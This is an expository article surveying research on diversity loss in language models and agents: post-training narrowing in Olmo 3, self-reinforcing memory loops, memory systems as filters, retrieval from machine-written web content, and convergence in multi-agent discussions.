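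The developers of Olmo 3, an open family of models, published checkpoints from each stage of post-training, so Karouzos and colleagues could test the model at different stages. They tested 13 checkpoints, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summaries, code, math, stories and contested questions. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured the average embedding distance between them.

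The checkpoints belong to three lineages that start from the same base model. For the Think lineage, the developers fine-tuned the model on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model but has the same optimum as RLHF. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can check. The Instruct lineage had the same stages, but its fine-tuning examples came from a wider range of sources. For RL-Zero, the developers skipped fine-tuning and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

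| Lineage | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks. Think lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences or rewards. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the example answers, so if the examples come from two models with similar habits, a model fits them best by reproducing those habits. Little variety then remained for preference training to remove. Instruct had more variety left after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training removed 23% of the base level. The breadth of the example data therefore affects variety, as do RLHF and related methods.

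The 62% and 38% figures are hard to compare, however, because the developers started Instruct's fine-tuning from the Think model that had already lost 62%, so the 38% reflects a partial recovery. This gives some support to the case for broad data, since retraining on more sources widened a model that had already narrowed. But the new examples also differed in other ways, such as leaving out the written reasoning, and by the end of training the two lineages had almost the same diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the mix of data affects when and how sharply a model narrows, but perhaps not how narrow it ends up.

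The RL-Zero result is harder to reconcile with the theory. RL-Zero's developers used no KL penalty, so perfect training would have ended in a degenerate distribution. Yet the models kept 93% of their variety, probably because they had not moved far from the base model. On grade-school math problems, they got 50% to 61% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. In story writing, a judge preferred them to the base model only about half the time.

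GX-Chen and colleagues also saw less collapse in their experiment with creative requests than their theory might suggest. Two ordinary reinforcement learning methods reduced a small chat model's average number of distinct answers from 4.01 to 3.96 and 3.88, and both drops are well within the margin of error. The formula for the optimum predicts which way training pushes a model better than it predicts how far the model has moved when training stops.

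GPT models judged some of Instruct's preference pairs, so human raters' typicality bias can't fully explain its losses in diversity. Model judges may have a similar bias, but the HelpSteer test examined human raters.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the narrowing came from the reasoning that the Think models do before answering. Skipping the reasoning lowered accuracy on the grade-school problems by 18% but barely changed the diversity of the answers, so the narrowing was in the models' weights rather than the reasoning format.

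The size of the loss varied by task. Think lost 78% of its diversity on a set of questions about values and contested topics. For story prompts, the Vendi Score of 16 stories fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for both Think and Instruct. Yet a language model judge chose their stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. Such judges have biases, but a gap that large suggests that developers got something valuable in exchange for the lost variety.

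### Wrong answers as a source of variety

Some of the variety the models lost was in wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the drop in diversity remained when they counted only correct answers. On HumanEval, a coding test, less than 10% remained, so nearly all of the lost variety had come from errors. The share was 38% on another coding test, 57% to 64% on math problems, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

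Post-training therefore removes mostly errors on some tasks and mostly good alternatives on others. Stories and opinion pieces have no correct answers to check against, so the researchers could not make this calculation for the kind of writing the city agent does.

Concentration can also make errors worse. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 sampled answers gave worse results than taking the single answer the model produced by always choosing the most likely token. If a model's most common answer is wrong, drawing more samples mostly repeats the mistake.

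### Why different companies' models give similar answers

If two companies pretrain on similar text, their reference models will tend to favor the same answers, and sharpening makes both models give those answers more often. In the tram example, two models with the same starting probabilities would pick the same lesson 49% of the time after sharpening, up from 30% before, even if neither had been exposed to the other's output.

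Jiang and colleagues measured this kind of resemblance among 25 models. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description for phone cases. The researchers also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, these came from about eight models. If every model had its own style, all 50 would have come from a single model.

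Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed answers from 43 of the models in the original project to estimate how much of this similarity comes from the shared prompt. Two answers to the same prompt typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, which is about the bottom of the range of similarity between models. Complete mixing would give a count of about 22 models, so the count of eight is closer to full separation.

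Some agreement remains after this correction. Answers to the same prompt exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas. In the original researchers' data, 90.2% of the metaphors about time included a river, an even higher share than in the newer models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Without a sample of human answers to the same prompts, nobody can tell how much of the agreement comes from training and how much was already in human writing.

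Machine-written training data may also make models more alike. For example, the published training data for Olmo 3 includes answers from DeepSeek, Qwen's QwQ and several of OpenAI's GPT models. Another developer who fine-tuned on answers from the same models would probably pick up some of the same habits.

### Models that vary too much

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model narrower than people are. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared the two using the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. Dividing the model's probability by the human one gives a collision ratio:

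R = Σ q(y)² / Σ p(y)²

Here q is the model's distribution and p is the human one. A ratio above 1 means the model is narrower than people, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied, or over-dispersed. If people's lessons from the tram story followed the original probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the sharpened model would have a ratio of 0.49/0.30, or about 1.6.

The researchers asked four small chat models to answer questions from three large opinion surveys as if they belonged to particular demographic groups. Three had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth was close to the human level. They then fine-tuned all four models on real respondents' answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model came within 10% of the human level on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could make a model worse, and the one that started closest to the human level temporarily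 reached a ratio of 2.22.

For each programming problem, the researchers compared the structural variety of the same models' programs with that of solutions people had submitted. The two Gemma models were less varied than people and the two Qwen models were more varied, with median ratios of model to human variety ranging from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four ratios closer to 1. However, the human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the extra variety may have come from programs that did not work.

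Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model's variety can differ from that of the distribution it is learning:

|Σ p(y)² − Σ q(y)²| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

For example, if the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model is 0.01, their collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. A model that has accurately learned a varied set of answers can't give much less varied answers itself. The method that narrowed Olmo 3's output when the examples came from two models can therefore widen a model's output when the examples come from thousands of people.

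Preference training narrows output less consistently than the early results on summaries suggested. Skobelev and colleagues note that Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful loss of diversity when their models followed general instructions. Where preference training does narrow a model, collecting more of the same preference data does not fix the problem. More data gives a better estimate of what raters prefer, including their taste for the familiar, but the target distribution stays just as sharp.

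## What happens when an agent reads its own past?

Training sets an agent's initial probabilities, but its behavior can keep changing for weeks without further training. Each post the agent stores can become part of the context for a later one, and a context full of similar posts makes another similar post more likely.

### How one post leads to the next

When the city agent's memory system put the bridge post into the context, the agent became more likely to include a lesson about maintenance in the tram post. The tram post then became another example for the next search to find.

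How much this loop narrows the output depends on how the agent copies its old posts. Suppose an agent without a memory would write about maintenance 40% of the time. With a memory, it repeats the lesson of a randomly chosen old post half the time and otherwise chooses a topic as it would without one. If its first three posts happen to be about maintenance, the chance that the fourth will be too is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%. Later posts dilute the early ones so slowly that after six weeks of daily posts, the expected share of maintenance posts is still 57%.

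Suppose the agent retrieves five random posts and writes about maintenance whenever at least three of them are about maintenance. If 60% of the stored posts are about maintenance, there is a 68% chance that the next one will be too. If the share is 40%, the chance is 32%. A theme therefore tends to grow if it fills more than half of the memory and shrink if it fills less, so a theme that gains an early majority by chance can keep it permanently.

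Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, found this kind of tipping in agents that answer factual questions from a store of records and add their answers to it. In 220 runs that began with 90% false records, most stores ended up either mostly false or largely corrected. Only 3.6% finished in a middle range, compared with the 20.6% expected if outcomes had been evenly spread. The models were more likely to copy a falsehood when more of the retrieved records contained it. In a comparison where the chance of copying did not depend on the records, 113 of 300 runs finished in the middle.

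When all the retrieved records were false, the models copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least and 41% of the time for those they knew best. A moral that an agent keeps repeating may be harder to dislodge than a false fact, because the model has no knowledge that contradicts it. But these experiments measured errors rather than repetition, and the agents retrieved records at random. When they instead ranked records by embedding, as many agents do, the share of runs that ended up mostly false changed by 50 percentage points.

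### Circuits that copy earlier text

Part of the copying may come from a known mechanism inside language models. Most current models process text with many small units called attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens in the context and passes on information from those with the highest weights. An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns. It finds an earlier place where the current token appeared, attends to the token that followed it there, and makes that token more likely to come next:

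A B … A → B

If several old posts in the context contain the phrase "the unseen work of maintenance" and the model has just written "the unseen work of", an induction head raises the probability of "maintenance". The same mechanism helps a model reuse an unfamiliar name correctly.

Kong and colleagues looked for induction heads in a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by giving it the same sequence of random tokens twice in a row. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning to guide a prediction, so a head that attends to the right place in the first copy must be following the pattern. They then ran transcripts of their model conversations through Llama and looked at tokens that had appeared before. The four strongest induction heads put 21.4% of their attention on places where the token was followed by its most common continuation in the transcript, compared with 12.9% on matched places where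 something else followed.

The model's predictions favored the common continuation too. Across 759 cases, it was on average roughly 50 times as likely as the alternatives, and it was the model's top prediction 61.1% of the time. The heads' preference for common continuations grew slightly stronger as the conversations went on.

This is suggestive but doesn't establish that induction heads narrow a conversation. The researchers observed the heads rather than switching them off, and only in one model. Some of the 50-fold advantage probably reflects ordinary English, where "to" usually follows "according" whatever the context. Induction heads also copy tokens, while the conversations narrowed in meaning even as their vocabulary grew. Token copying is a more natural explanation for a catchphrase like "Stay in the manifest" than for a moral that returns in new words each time.

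Kong and colleagues also tracked which words from the early rounds stayed in use. After 200 rounds, 92% of the most common early words still appeared, compared with 17% of the rarest. They interpret this as the loop gradually removing unlikely words, but rare words are less likely to reappear in any text, including human writing.

### Three copies of a model with nothing to discuss

The conversations were an extreme case of an agent reading its own past. Kong and colleagues put three copies of a model together and told each one that it existed "in an infinite space with no constraints or rules". The copies had no topic, task or reward. They spoke in random order in each round, and each copy's context contained recent messages and older ones retrieved by a memory system. Another model decided who received each message. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude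 Sonnet 5, with three runs of 1,000 rounds for each model.

The agents kept using new words. In the last 200 rounds, they introduced 7 new words per 1,000, twice as many as random draws from each run's overall word frequencies would have produced. But they covered fewer subjects over time. As measured by a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, each ten-round stretch covered the equivalent of 2.4 topics in the first 100 rounds and 1.6 in the last 100.

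The Vendi Score measures the effective number of different fragments in a sample. For ten short fragments, it fell from 7.2 in the first third of a conversation to 7.0 in the last third. The conversations narrowed by both measures, but the drop was only about 3% by the Vendi Score, compared with about 31% by the other measure.

Kong and colleagues mainly measured the distance between each ten-round stretch of a conversation and the opening one. This distance rose early and then leveled off, averaging 0.19 over the last 500 rounds. The researchers treat the plateau as a sign of collapse, but human discussions level off too. In 2,000 Reddit threads, the average distance from the first comment was 0.69 for the second comment and 0.75 for the 92nd. For the models' messages, it rose from 0.28 to 0.46 over the same span. This was a larger increase, but the models still stayed closer to where they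 began, so the low level of their plateau is better evidence of narrowness than the plateau itself.

A more closely matched comparison used six questions from the AskReddit forum. The researchers gave each question to three copies of a model and compared 20,000 tokens of the resulting conversation with 20,000 tokens of human replies. Twenty 100-token passages from the human replies contained the equivalent of 11.2 different passages, compared with 5.0 for the models' conversations. Adjusting for the larger number of participants in the human threads reduced the gap by about a quarter.

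Most of this gap was present near the start. Between the first three tenths of a discussion and the last three tenths, the models' score fell by the equivalent of 0.3 passages, while the human score rose by 0.5. This suggests that the models were narrow mainly because of their training or instructions, and that the loop made them somewhat narrower. But the models may have influenced each other very quickly, since even the first tenth of a discussion contained 2,000 tokens.

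A single model that read only its own output for 200 rounds also leveled off, so the plateau did not depend on having several agents. None of the four models tested differed reliably from its three-copy version on this measure. The single model's vocabulary also stayed small, so a reader would have noticed its repetition more easily.

The loop also did not make different models sound the same. Kong and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of the five models had written a message. Over 1,000 rounds, it gave the correct model an average probability of 0.97 for messages from GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.99 for those from Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.20 for random guessing. Self-conditioning can therefore make an agent's own output less diverse without making it resemble that of agents built on other models.

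### Attempts to break the loop

Kong and colleagues tried thirteen ways to restore variety, and none reliably widened the range of coherent ideas. One periodically added unrelated text from outside, while the other twelve changed only the agents, their settings or their instructions.

More randomness expanded the vocabulary without broadening the ideas. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 model 36-fold, while the average distance of its output from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. At the highest setting, the text broke down into fragments of code and several languages. Another method penalized tokens that would bring a message closer to recent ones, but average distance from the start fell from 0.144 to 0.110 and separate runs became more alike.

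Instructions did not help reliably either. One prompt told the agents to treat their memory as a blacklist and choose a direction that differed in at least three ways, such as topic, setting and format. Others gave each agent its own persona, sometimes based on the biography of a well-known scholar. A brainstorming prompt assigned one agent to propose ideas, one to criticize them and one to keep several lines of thought going. With GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4, the brainstorming conversations stayed closer to their starting point than those with the ordinary prompt.

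The memory system normally selected the most relevant records. One experiment tried to make the selection more varied by drawing on recent, older and much older rounds, removing near-duplicates, and temporarily excluding any record selected twice in a row. The records still came only from the agent's own past, and the change did not reliably increase variety within a run. Separate runs of GPT-4-mini and GPT-5.6 Luna became more alike.

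Conversations with five or ten copies, a mix of three models, or different agent software did not reliably widen the range either. The researchers also adjusted the model's internal activations to reduce sycophancy, its tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to. This cut a measure of sycophancy by 58%, but the conversations narrowed as before. They also narrowed with two "uncensored" models, which had been fine-tuned to refuse fewer requests. This makes safety refusals an unlikely cause, but it is weak evidence about training in general, since those models had been fine-tuned too.

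Three runs per condition are enough to detect only large effects. With AutoGen, a different framework for running agents, Phi-4's average distance from the start rose by an estimated 0.20, more than its usual average of about 0.17, but the runs varied so much that the increase was not statistically significant. The researchers also tested only one or a few versions of each remedy. An agent with nothing to discuss may also behave differently from one that reads the news every morning.

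### Memory as a filter

A memory system selects what to store and what to retrieve, so it passes on only part of an agent's past. Tan and colleagues built MemBubble to measure how much variety this selection removes. They took 1,000 preferences from real conversations between people and chatbots, then wrote a question for each in the same category but about a different situation. For example, if someone preferred Python for one kind of program, the question would ask which programming language to use for another purpose. The preference was relevant to the question, but other answers were just as reasonable. The researchers built a history by mixing the original conversation with up to 50 unrelated ones, and each model answered the question ten times.

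The experiment covered six models and five memory systems. NaiveRAG is a simple baseline that retrieves relevant conversations from the original history. The other four, MemoryBank, A-Mem, mem0 and MemoryOS, build a separate memory from the history and search that. The table shows results averaged over the six models and compares each system with a model that received only the question.

| What the model received | Change in number of distinct answers | Change in class entropy |
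|---|---|---|
| Full history | +1.8% | +2.4% |
| MemoryOS | −16.5% | −21.8% |
| NaiveRAG | −17.1% | −22.8% |
| MemoryBank | −28.6% | −39.6% |
| A-Mem | −28.7% | −39.9% |
| mem0 | −33.9% | −46.7% |

Across the five systems, class entropy was 34.7% lower on average than with the full history. All ten answers were equivalent in about 34% of cases, compared with 9.5% with the full history and 6% with no history. The full history affected models differently, reducing entropy by 0.33 bits for Claude Haiku 4.5 but raising it by 0.22 bits for GLM-5.3-flash.

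The full history contained the same preference the memory systems used, so having it in the context was not enough to narrow the answers. The answers seem to have narrowed because the memory systems selected the preference and showed it to the model with little else around it. NaiveRAG retrieved whole conversations without condensing them and still lost more than a fifth of the entropy, which supports this explanation. But the researchers did not test the mechanism. A model may also pay less attention to one preference in 30,000 tokens of text, whether or not a memory system is involved.

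The number of records retrieved made less difference. For GPT-5.6 Luna, raising it from 1 to 20 reduced A-Mem's loss from 1.29 to 1.07 distinct answers and increased mem0's from 1.13 to 1.16.

Adding unrelated conversations to the history helped more. On a subset of 200 questions, going from 0 to 100 such conversations reduced MemoryOS's loss from 1.27 to 0.40 distinct answers and mem0's from 1.24 to 0.93. No system matched the variety of a model without memory. The researchers drew the conversations at random, so adding more of them also made the history more varied, and the experiment can't separate the effect of number from that of variety. Still, the result suggests that memory narrows an agent's answers less when its past is more varied, perhaps because the search has other records to find.

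MemBubble's memories held users' preferences rather than the agent's own writing, and the histories never changed. The benchmark therefore measures how memory narrows output once, not what happens when that output is fed back into memory. The city agent's posts do go back into memory, so if its memory system narrows each post in a similar way, the effect could build up over time. Users may also not have wanted some of the lost variety, since a person who likes Python might be happy to hear Python recommended again.

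### Does removing memory help?

If memory narrows an agent's output, the obvious remedy is to take it away. Two studies that tried this reached opposite conclusions.

Chu, Chen and Nakayama (2024), in *Exploring and Controlling Diversity in LLM-Agent Conversation*, used records from a simulated town of AI characters. They chose 20 moments when two characters were about to talk and ran each conversation ten times from the same starting point. The prompt contained descriptions of the characters, their memories, their previous conversations and their surroundings. The memories took up about 1,300 of the prompt's roughly 2,100 words.

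The ten versions of a conversation were more alike later in the simulated day, and removing the memories and previous conversations reduced this effect. Removing only the memories lowered the average similarity between versions from 0.791 to 0.736 and raised distinct-3 from 0.535 to 0.636. With only the instructions and the current conversation left, similarity fell to 0.511 and distinct-3 rose to 0.800.

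Restoring only the memory that the model had attended to most undid much of this gain, lowering distinct-3 from 0.800 to 0.595. As in MemBubble, a small amount of prominent material had a large effect. Removing the character descriptions, however, made the conversations slightly more alike, so not everything in the prompt reduced variety.

Kong and colleagues found the reverse when they switched off long-term memory for GPT-4-mini. The agents used more words, but separate runs became more similar in meaning, with the average distance between them falling by 0.18. Distance from the start also fell, though that result was less certain. The experiment had only three runs of 200 rounds, and the agents could still see the most recent messages.

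The two studies measured different kinds of variety. Chu and colleagues reran one conversation from a single saved state, so all ten versions had the same memories, which made them more alike. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, each run built up its own memories, so removing them took away one source of difference between runs.

An agent without memory also has no record of what it has already said, and the leading models on NoveltyBench came close to human variety only when shown their earlier answers. Chu and colleagues found something similar when they had a model write ten possible replies in one pass and then picked one at random. Similarity fell from 0.791 to 0.634, a much larger change than removing the memories produced, but the replies were about half as long and less coherent.

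Clearing the city agent's memory could therefore make ten drafts about the same article more varied while making its posts more repetitive from one week to the next. Two city agents with different memories might also become more alike if both were cleared. To find out whether memory is the problem, the owner would need to compare the drafts and the weekly posts separately.

Chu and colleagues' own remedy removes only part of the context. It drops items from the prompt, starting with those that receive the most attention from the model, until a chosen share of the attention is gone. At the setting they compared with other methods, distinct-3 rose from 0.535 to 0.594, and GPT-4 rated the conversations as more coherent. But an agent can contradict a record it no longer has, so the researchers added a step that checks each reply against the deleted items and replaces the reply if they conflict.

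### Rules an agent writes for itself

Many agents store lessons as well as records of what they did. The city agent might note that its best posts are about the hidden upkeep behind the news. This note is shorter than the posts and applies to almost any subject, so reading it could narrow the agent's output more than rereading the posts would.

Xiong and colleagues (2025) used the term "experience-following" for agents' tendency to repeat what is in their stored records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a related cycle they call error reproduction. An agent writes down a faulty rule and follows it in a later task, and the software stores a record of that task. When the agent draws lessons from the record, it can arrive at the same faulty rule again, even if someone has deleted the original.

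The researchers compared agents that kept their rules with agents that wrote new guidance for each task and threw it away afterward. Both kinds kept records of their past tasks. The tests were simulated household chores (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). The table gives the percentage of new tasks each agent completed.

| Model and test | Rules kept | Rules discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household chores | 26.7 | 54.7 |
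| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 92.7 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 47.3 | 54.0 |

Discarding the rules helped in all four cases, and by far the most for Llama 4 Scout. The scores measure success rather than variety, so they don't show that the agents became less repetitive. The evidence for the full cycle is also indirect. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later rules, but these could arise if the model tends to draw the same wrong conclusion from similar records.

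Their distinction between rules and records does matter for anyone cleaning up an agent's memory. If the owner of the city agent deletes the note about hidden upkeep, the posts it influenced are still in the store. The agent may well write the note again if it reviews those posts for lessons.

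## Can narrow or machine-written sources cause sameness?

Even an agent with a clean memory can only write about what it reads. Its feeds and searches return only a few of the web's billions of pages, and those may contain much the same information.

### How a diet narrows on a large web

Suppose the owner of the city agent gives it a search tool. During a week of tram delays, it searches for "why are trams late", "tram delay causes" and "tram punctuality problems". These queries mean nearly the same thing, so they return many of the same pages. If the agent runs thirty searches that return five pages each, and each search after the first returns only one new page, the 150 results include only 34 different pages. The agent may also stop at the first page that answers its question and never reach one that disagrees. Its instructions narrow the search further, because an agent told to write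 about city life has no reason to look up botany.

AI search engines, which write an answer from the pages they find, tend to show few sources. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025), they cited an average of 4.3 pages from 3.4 domains per answer, while traditional engines listed 10.3 pages from 7.3 domains. Their citations also favor certain sites. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) collected 2,848 answers from four AI search engines and found that their citations had a Gini index of 0.68, where 0 means every domain receives equally many citations and a value close to 1 means a single domain receives nearly all of them. But traditional search is concentrated too, and an AI search engine may read pages that it doesn't cite.

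The few pages an agent sees differ between search tools. According to *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), fewer than half the links in Google's AI Overviews matched its top ten ordinary results, and fewer than 60% matched its top hundred. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) cites a comparison of Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and Gemini on 11,500 queries, in which the average overlap between their sources was below 0.2. Overlap here is the number of shared sources divided by the number of sources in either list, so two lists of ten with three sources in common would score 3/17, or 0.18. Adding a second search engine is therefore a simple way to change which pages an agent reads, though different pages can still carry the same information.

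### Ten articles from one press release

A city council issues a press release about a bridge inspection, and ten news sites rewrite it. The agent finds ten articles with different headlines and wording, but they all contain the same four claims and leave out the same things.

Suppose each reporter who investigates the bridge has a 20% chance of discovering that the inspection was three years late. If ten reporters investigate separately, the chance that at least one finds out is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the press release omits the delay, ten or even a hundred rewrites of it have no chance of mentioning the delay. The number of independent origins behind the agent's sources is therefore what matters for its diet. An article that adds an interview with an engineer is partly independent, so the right count for ten articles may lie between one and ten.

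In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) deliberately created a similar situation. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten web pages and had a small GPT model combine random selections of them into 20 new articles designed to rank well in search. They then added the articles to the original pages one at a time, ending with 30 documents that contained little beyond what was in the original ten. By then, two-thirds of the documents were machine-written, but about 80% of the top ten results were, whether a keyword formula or a language model ranked them.

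The accuracy of the answers barely changed, staying at about 68% with keyword ranking and rising from 68% to 70% with the language model. An owner who checked only the agent's facts would not notice that its sources had changed. However, Yu and colleagues measured the share of machine-written results, not the variety of claims in them. An article that merges several pages could contain more claims than any one of those pages.

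### Counting claims instead of pages

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) counted claims to test for signs of knowledge collapse, a feared narrowing of the information people encounter as language models replace other sources. They use "epistemic diversity" to mean the variety of claims about the world in a set of texts.

The researchers gave 27 models the same 200 requests, such as one for an essay, about each of 155 topics. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, broke the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims. A program then put two claims in the same class if each logically implied the other, so "the Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall came down" would count as one. The researchers measured the diversity of a set of claims as the exponential of the entropy of its classes. This gives the effective number of different claims,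 much as the Vendi Score gives the effective number of different outputs.

A model with many rare claims needs a larger sample to reveal them, so equal samples would understate its lead. The researchers therefore estimated how complete each sample was. Completeness is roughly 1 − f/n, where n is the number of claims and f is the number that appear only once. If 20 of 100 claims appear once, about 80% of further claims should belong to classes already in the sample. The researchers cut the more complete samples to match the completeness of the least complete one before comparing them.

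The study used up to 40 pages from a Google search for each topic's name as a baseline. These pages contained the equivalent of 3,110 different claims per topic on average, 18.7% more than the 2,621 from GPT-5, the most varied model. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages was less complete than the models' samples. Models became more varied over about three years in every family except Qwen, so the study found no general decline in variety. The measure also counts false claims, so a higher score does not always mean better information.

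Retrieval closed part of the gap. When the models received passages from the top 20 search results, their estimated diversity rose from 940 to about 1,600 claims, a 70% increase. The researchers varied which relevant passages each request received, so an agent that retrieved the same passages every day might gain less.

Retrieval also helped more for general subjects and topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for topics about other countries. The researchers searched from the US region, which may have returned less varied pages about other places. Across 13 groups of topics, the gain from retrieval had a correlation of 0.73 with the variety of claims in the search results. Thirteen groups is a small sample, but the pattern fits Moltbook owners' reports that narrow material gave narrow output. It is also the best evidence so far that the variety of outside text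 matters, not just its presence.

### When the sources are machine-written

Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit of retrieval could disappear if machine-written text comes to dominate search results. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that around half of new articles had been AI-written since early 2025, according to Graphite's analysis of 55,400 English-language web pages. Graphite sells advice on becoming more visible in AI search, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

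In *RAG Collapse* (2026), Graphite researchers Druck and Smith simulated what happens when AI search retrieves pages based on its own earlier answers. Axios described the simulations in June 2026 in *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*. The researchers began with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for 1,019 questions. In each round, a model used the available pages to answer a question ten times, then expanded one of its answers into an article. In the most realistic version, the article joined a pool with the original pages, and a search tool picked the ten most relevant passages for the next round. Other versions replaced one original page per round, or all of them at once.

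Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in what the researchers call collapse. For questions that ask for a list, such as the best restaurants in a city, collapse meant that all ten answers named the same items. For other questions, it meant that the two answers in every pair they compared were paraphrases of each other. In the largest test of the search version, with 742 questions, the share of questions whose answers collapsed rose from 7% to 74%. In a control with no new articles, the answers did not collapse.

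Graphite's *AI Search Collapse*, a web version of the paper, follows one question about the best streamers on the video site Twitch. Initially, GPT-5.2 mentioned xQc in half its answers. After five rounds, xQc appeared in every answer, and Ninja, whom the model had often mentioned at first, had disappeared. Nine simulations ended with different sets of streamers. Two agents with separate pools could therefore each become repetitive without becoming alike, while agents that publish to the same web would be more likely to end up with the same list.

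The cause seems to be the model's own authorship rather than machine authorship in general. An AI detector classified about 40% of the original pages as wholly or partly machine-written, yet only about 3% of the list questions had collapsed before the model's own articles appeared. In the next round, the model cited 7.4% of the human-written pages, 9.4% of the other machine-written ones and 38.9% of its own. After Druck and Smith adjusted for eight quality ratings, including how directly a page answered the question, the model's own pages were still 26 percentage points more likely to be cited, while other machine-written pages had no advantage. The city agent's own published posts could therefore be a worse source for it than an ordinary machine-written blog.

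The simulations probably overstate how quickly this would happen on the real web, because the articles were expanded answers to the same question the model was asked again, and no new human writing was added between rounds. The researchers also did not test repeated additions by a different model, which might narrow the answers too. Axios notes that the study does not prove that real AI search is collapsing. OpenAI told Axios that it was "constantly refining" its search indexing and ranking.

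Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), academic researchers without Graphite's commercial interest, found a similar loop in *LLM Web Dynamics*. They gave three small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral a shared pool of 20 human posts about cryptocurrencies. At each step, every model read a random half of the pool, wrote one-sentence answers about the future of Bitcoin and added one of them to the pool. After 60 steps, 180 of the 200 texts were machine-written. By one measure, the distance between the models' average answers had fallen from about 20 to about 5, and each model's own answers had also become more alike.

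This experiment covered one question, and the number of texts each model read grew from 10 to 100. Large random samples from the same pool resemble each other more than small ones do, so the increase could explain some of the convergence. A second pool that grew at the same rate with human posts would have shown how much of the convergence was due to machine writing.

### Other agents as a source

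Messages from other agents count as outside material, but the agents may run on the same model and read the same feeds. In the closed-loop experiments of Kong and colleagues, copies of one model read only each other's output. Most groups of agents also have a task and some information, so how they share that information may affect how alike they become.

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss 20 research topics and write more than 10,000 proposals. In each setup, 50 groups discussed each topic. Agents playing early-career researchers produced the most varied proposals, with a Vendi Score of 8.08, while agents playing experts from different fields produced the least varied, with 4.65. Five human experts agreed with the Vendi Score's ranking in 87% of comparisons. Evidently, giving agents different specialties is not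 enough to make their ideas diverse.

The researchers argue that authority and rigid roles narrow a discussion. In groups with a leader, the other agents' messages had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening message, compared with 0.44 to the first speaker's message in early-career groups. But groups with a leader also had the second-highest diversity, with a Vendi Score of 6.93, compared with 5.57 for groups with no assigned roles. This may be because agents follow their own leader closely, while leaders of different groups start with different ideas.

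Increasing group size from three to seven agents raised the average Vendi Score only a little, from 3.09 to 3.32. The researchers emphasize that the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, but each group still wrote one proposal, so there was no reason to expect diversity to grow in proportion to the number of agents. If the average Vendi Score had stayed at 3.09, the score per agent would have fallen to 0.44.

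The agents produced more varied ideas early on when they wrote down their own before seeing anyone else's. Splitting them into changing subgroups also raised diversity partway through the discussion and preserved more disagreement. A language model judge gave the early-career groups' proposals a lower overall score than the expert groups' (7.9 versus 8.5 out of 10) but rated them easier to carry out (8.0 versus 6.4).

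*The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) tested whether communication between agents helps on 11 optimization problems, such as finding a short route through 100 cities. The study compared teams that used one model with teams that mixed Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini. The table gives the change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with agents that worked independently. The averages cover eight of the problems.

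| How the agents worked together | One model | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Revised a solution in turn | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| Reviewed and refined a solution | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Debated | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Divided the work under a planner | −0.163 | −0.145 |
| Proposed separately, then one combined | +0.012 | +0.016 |

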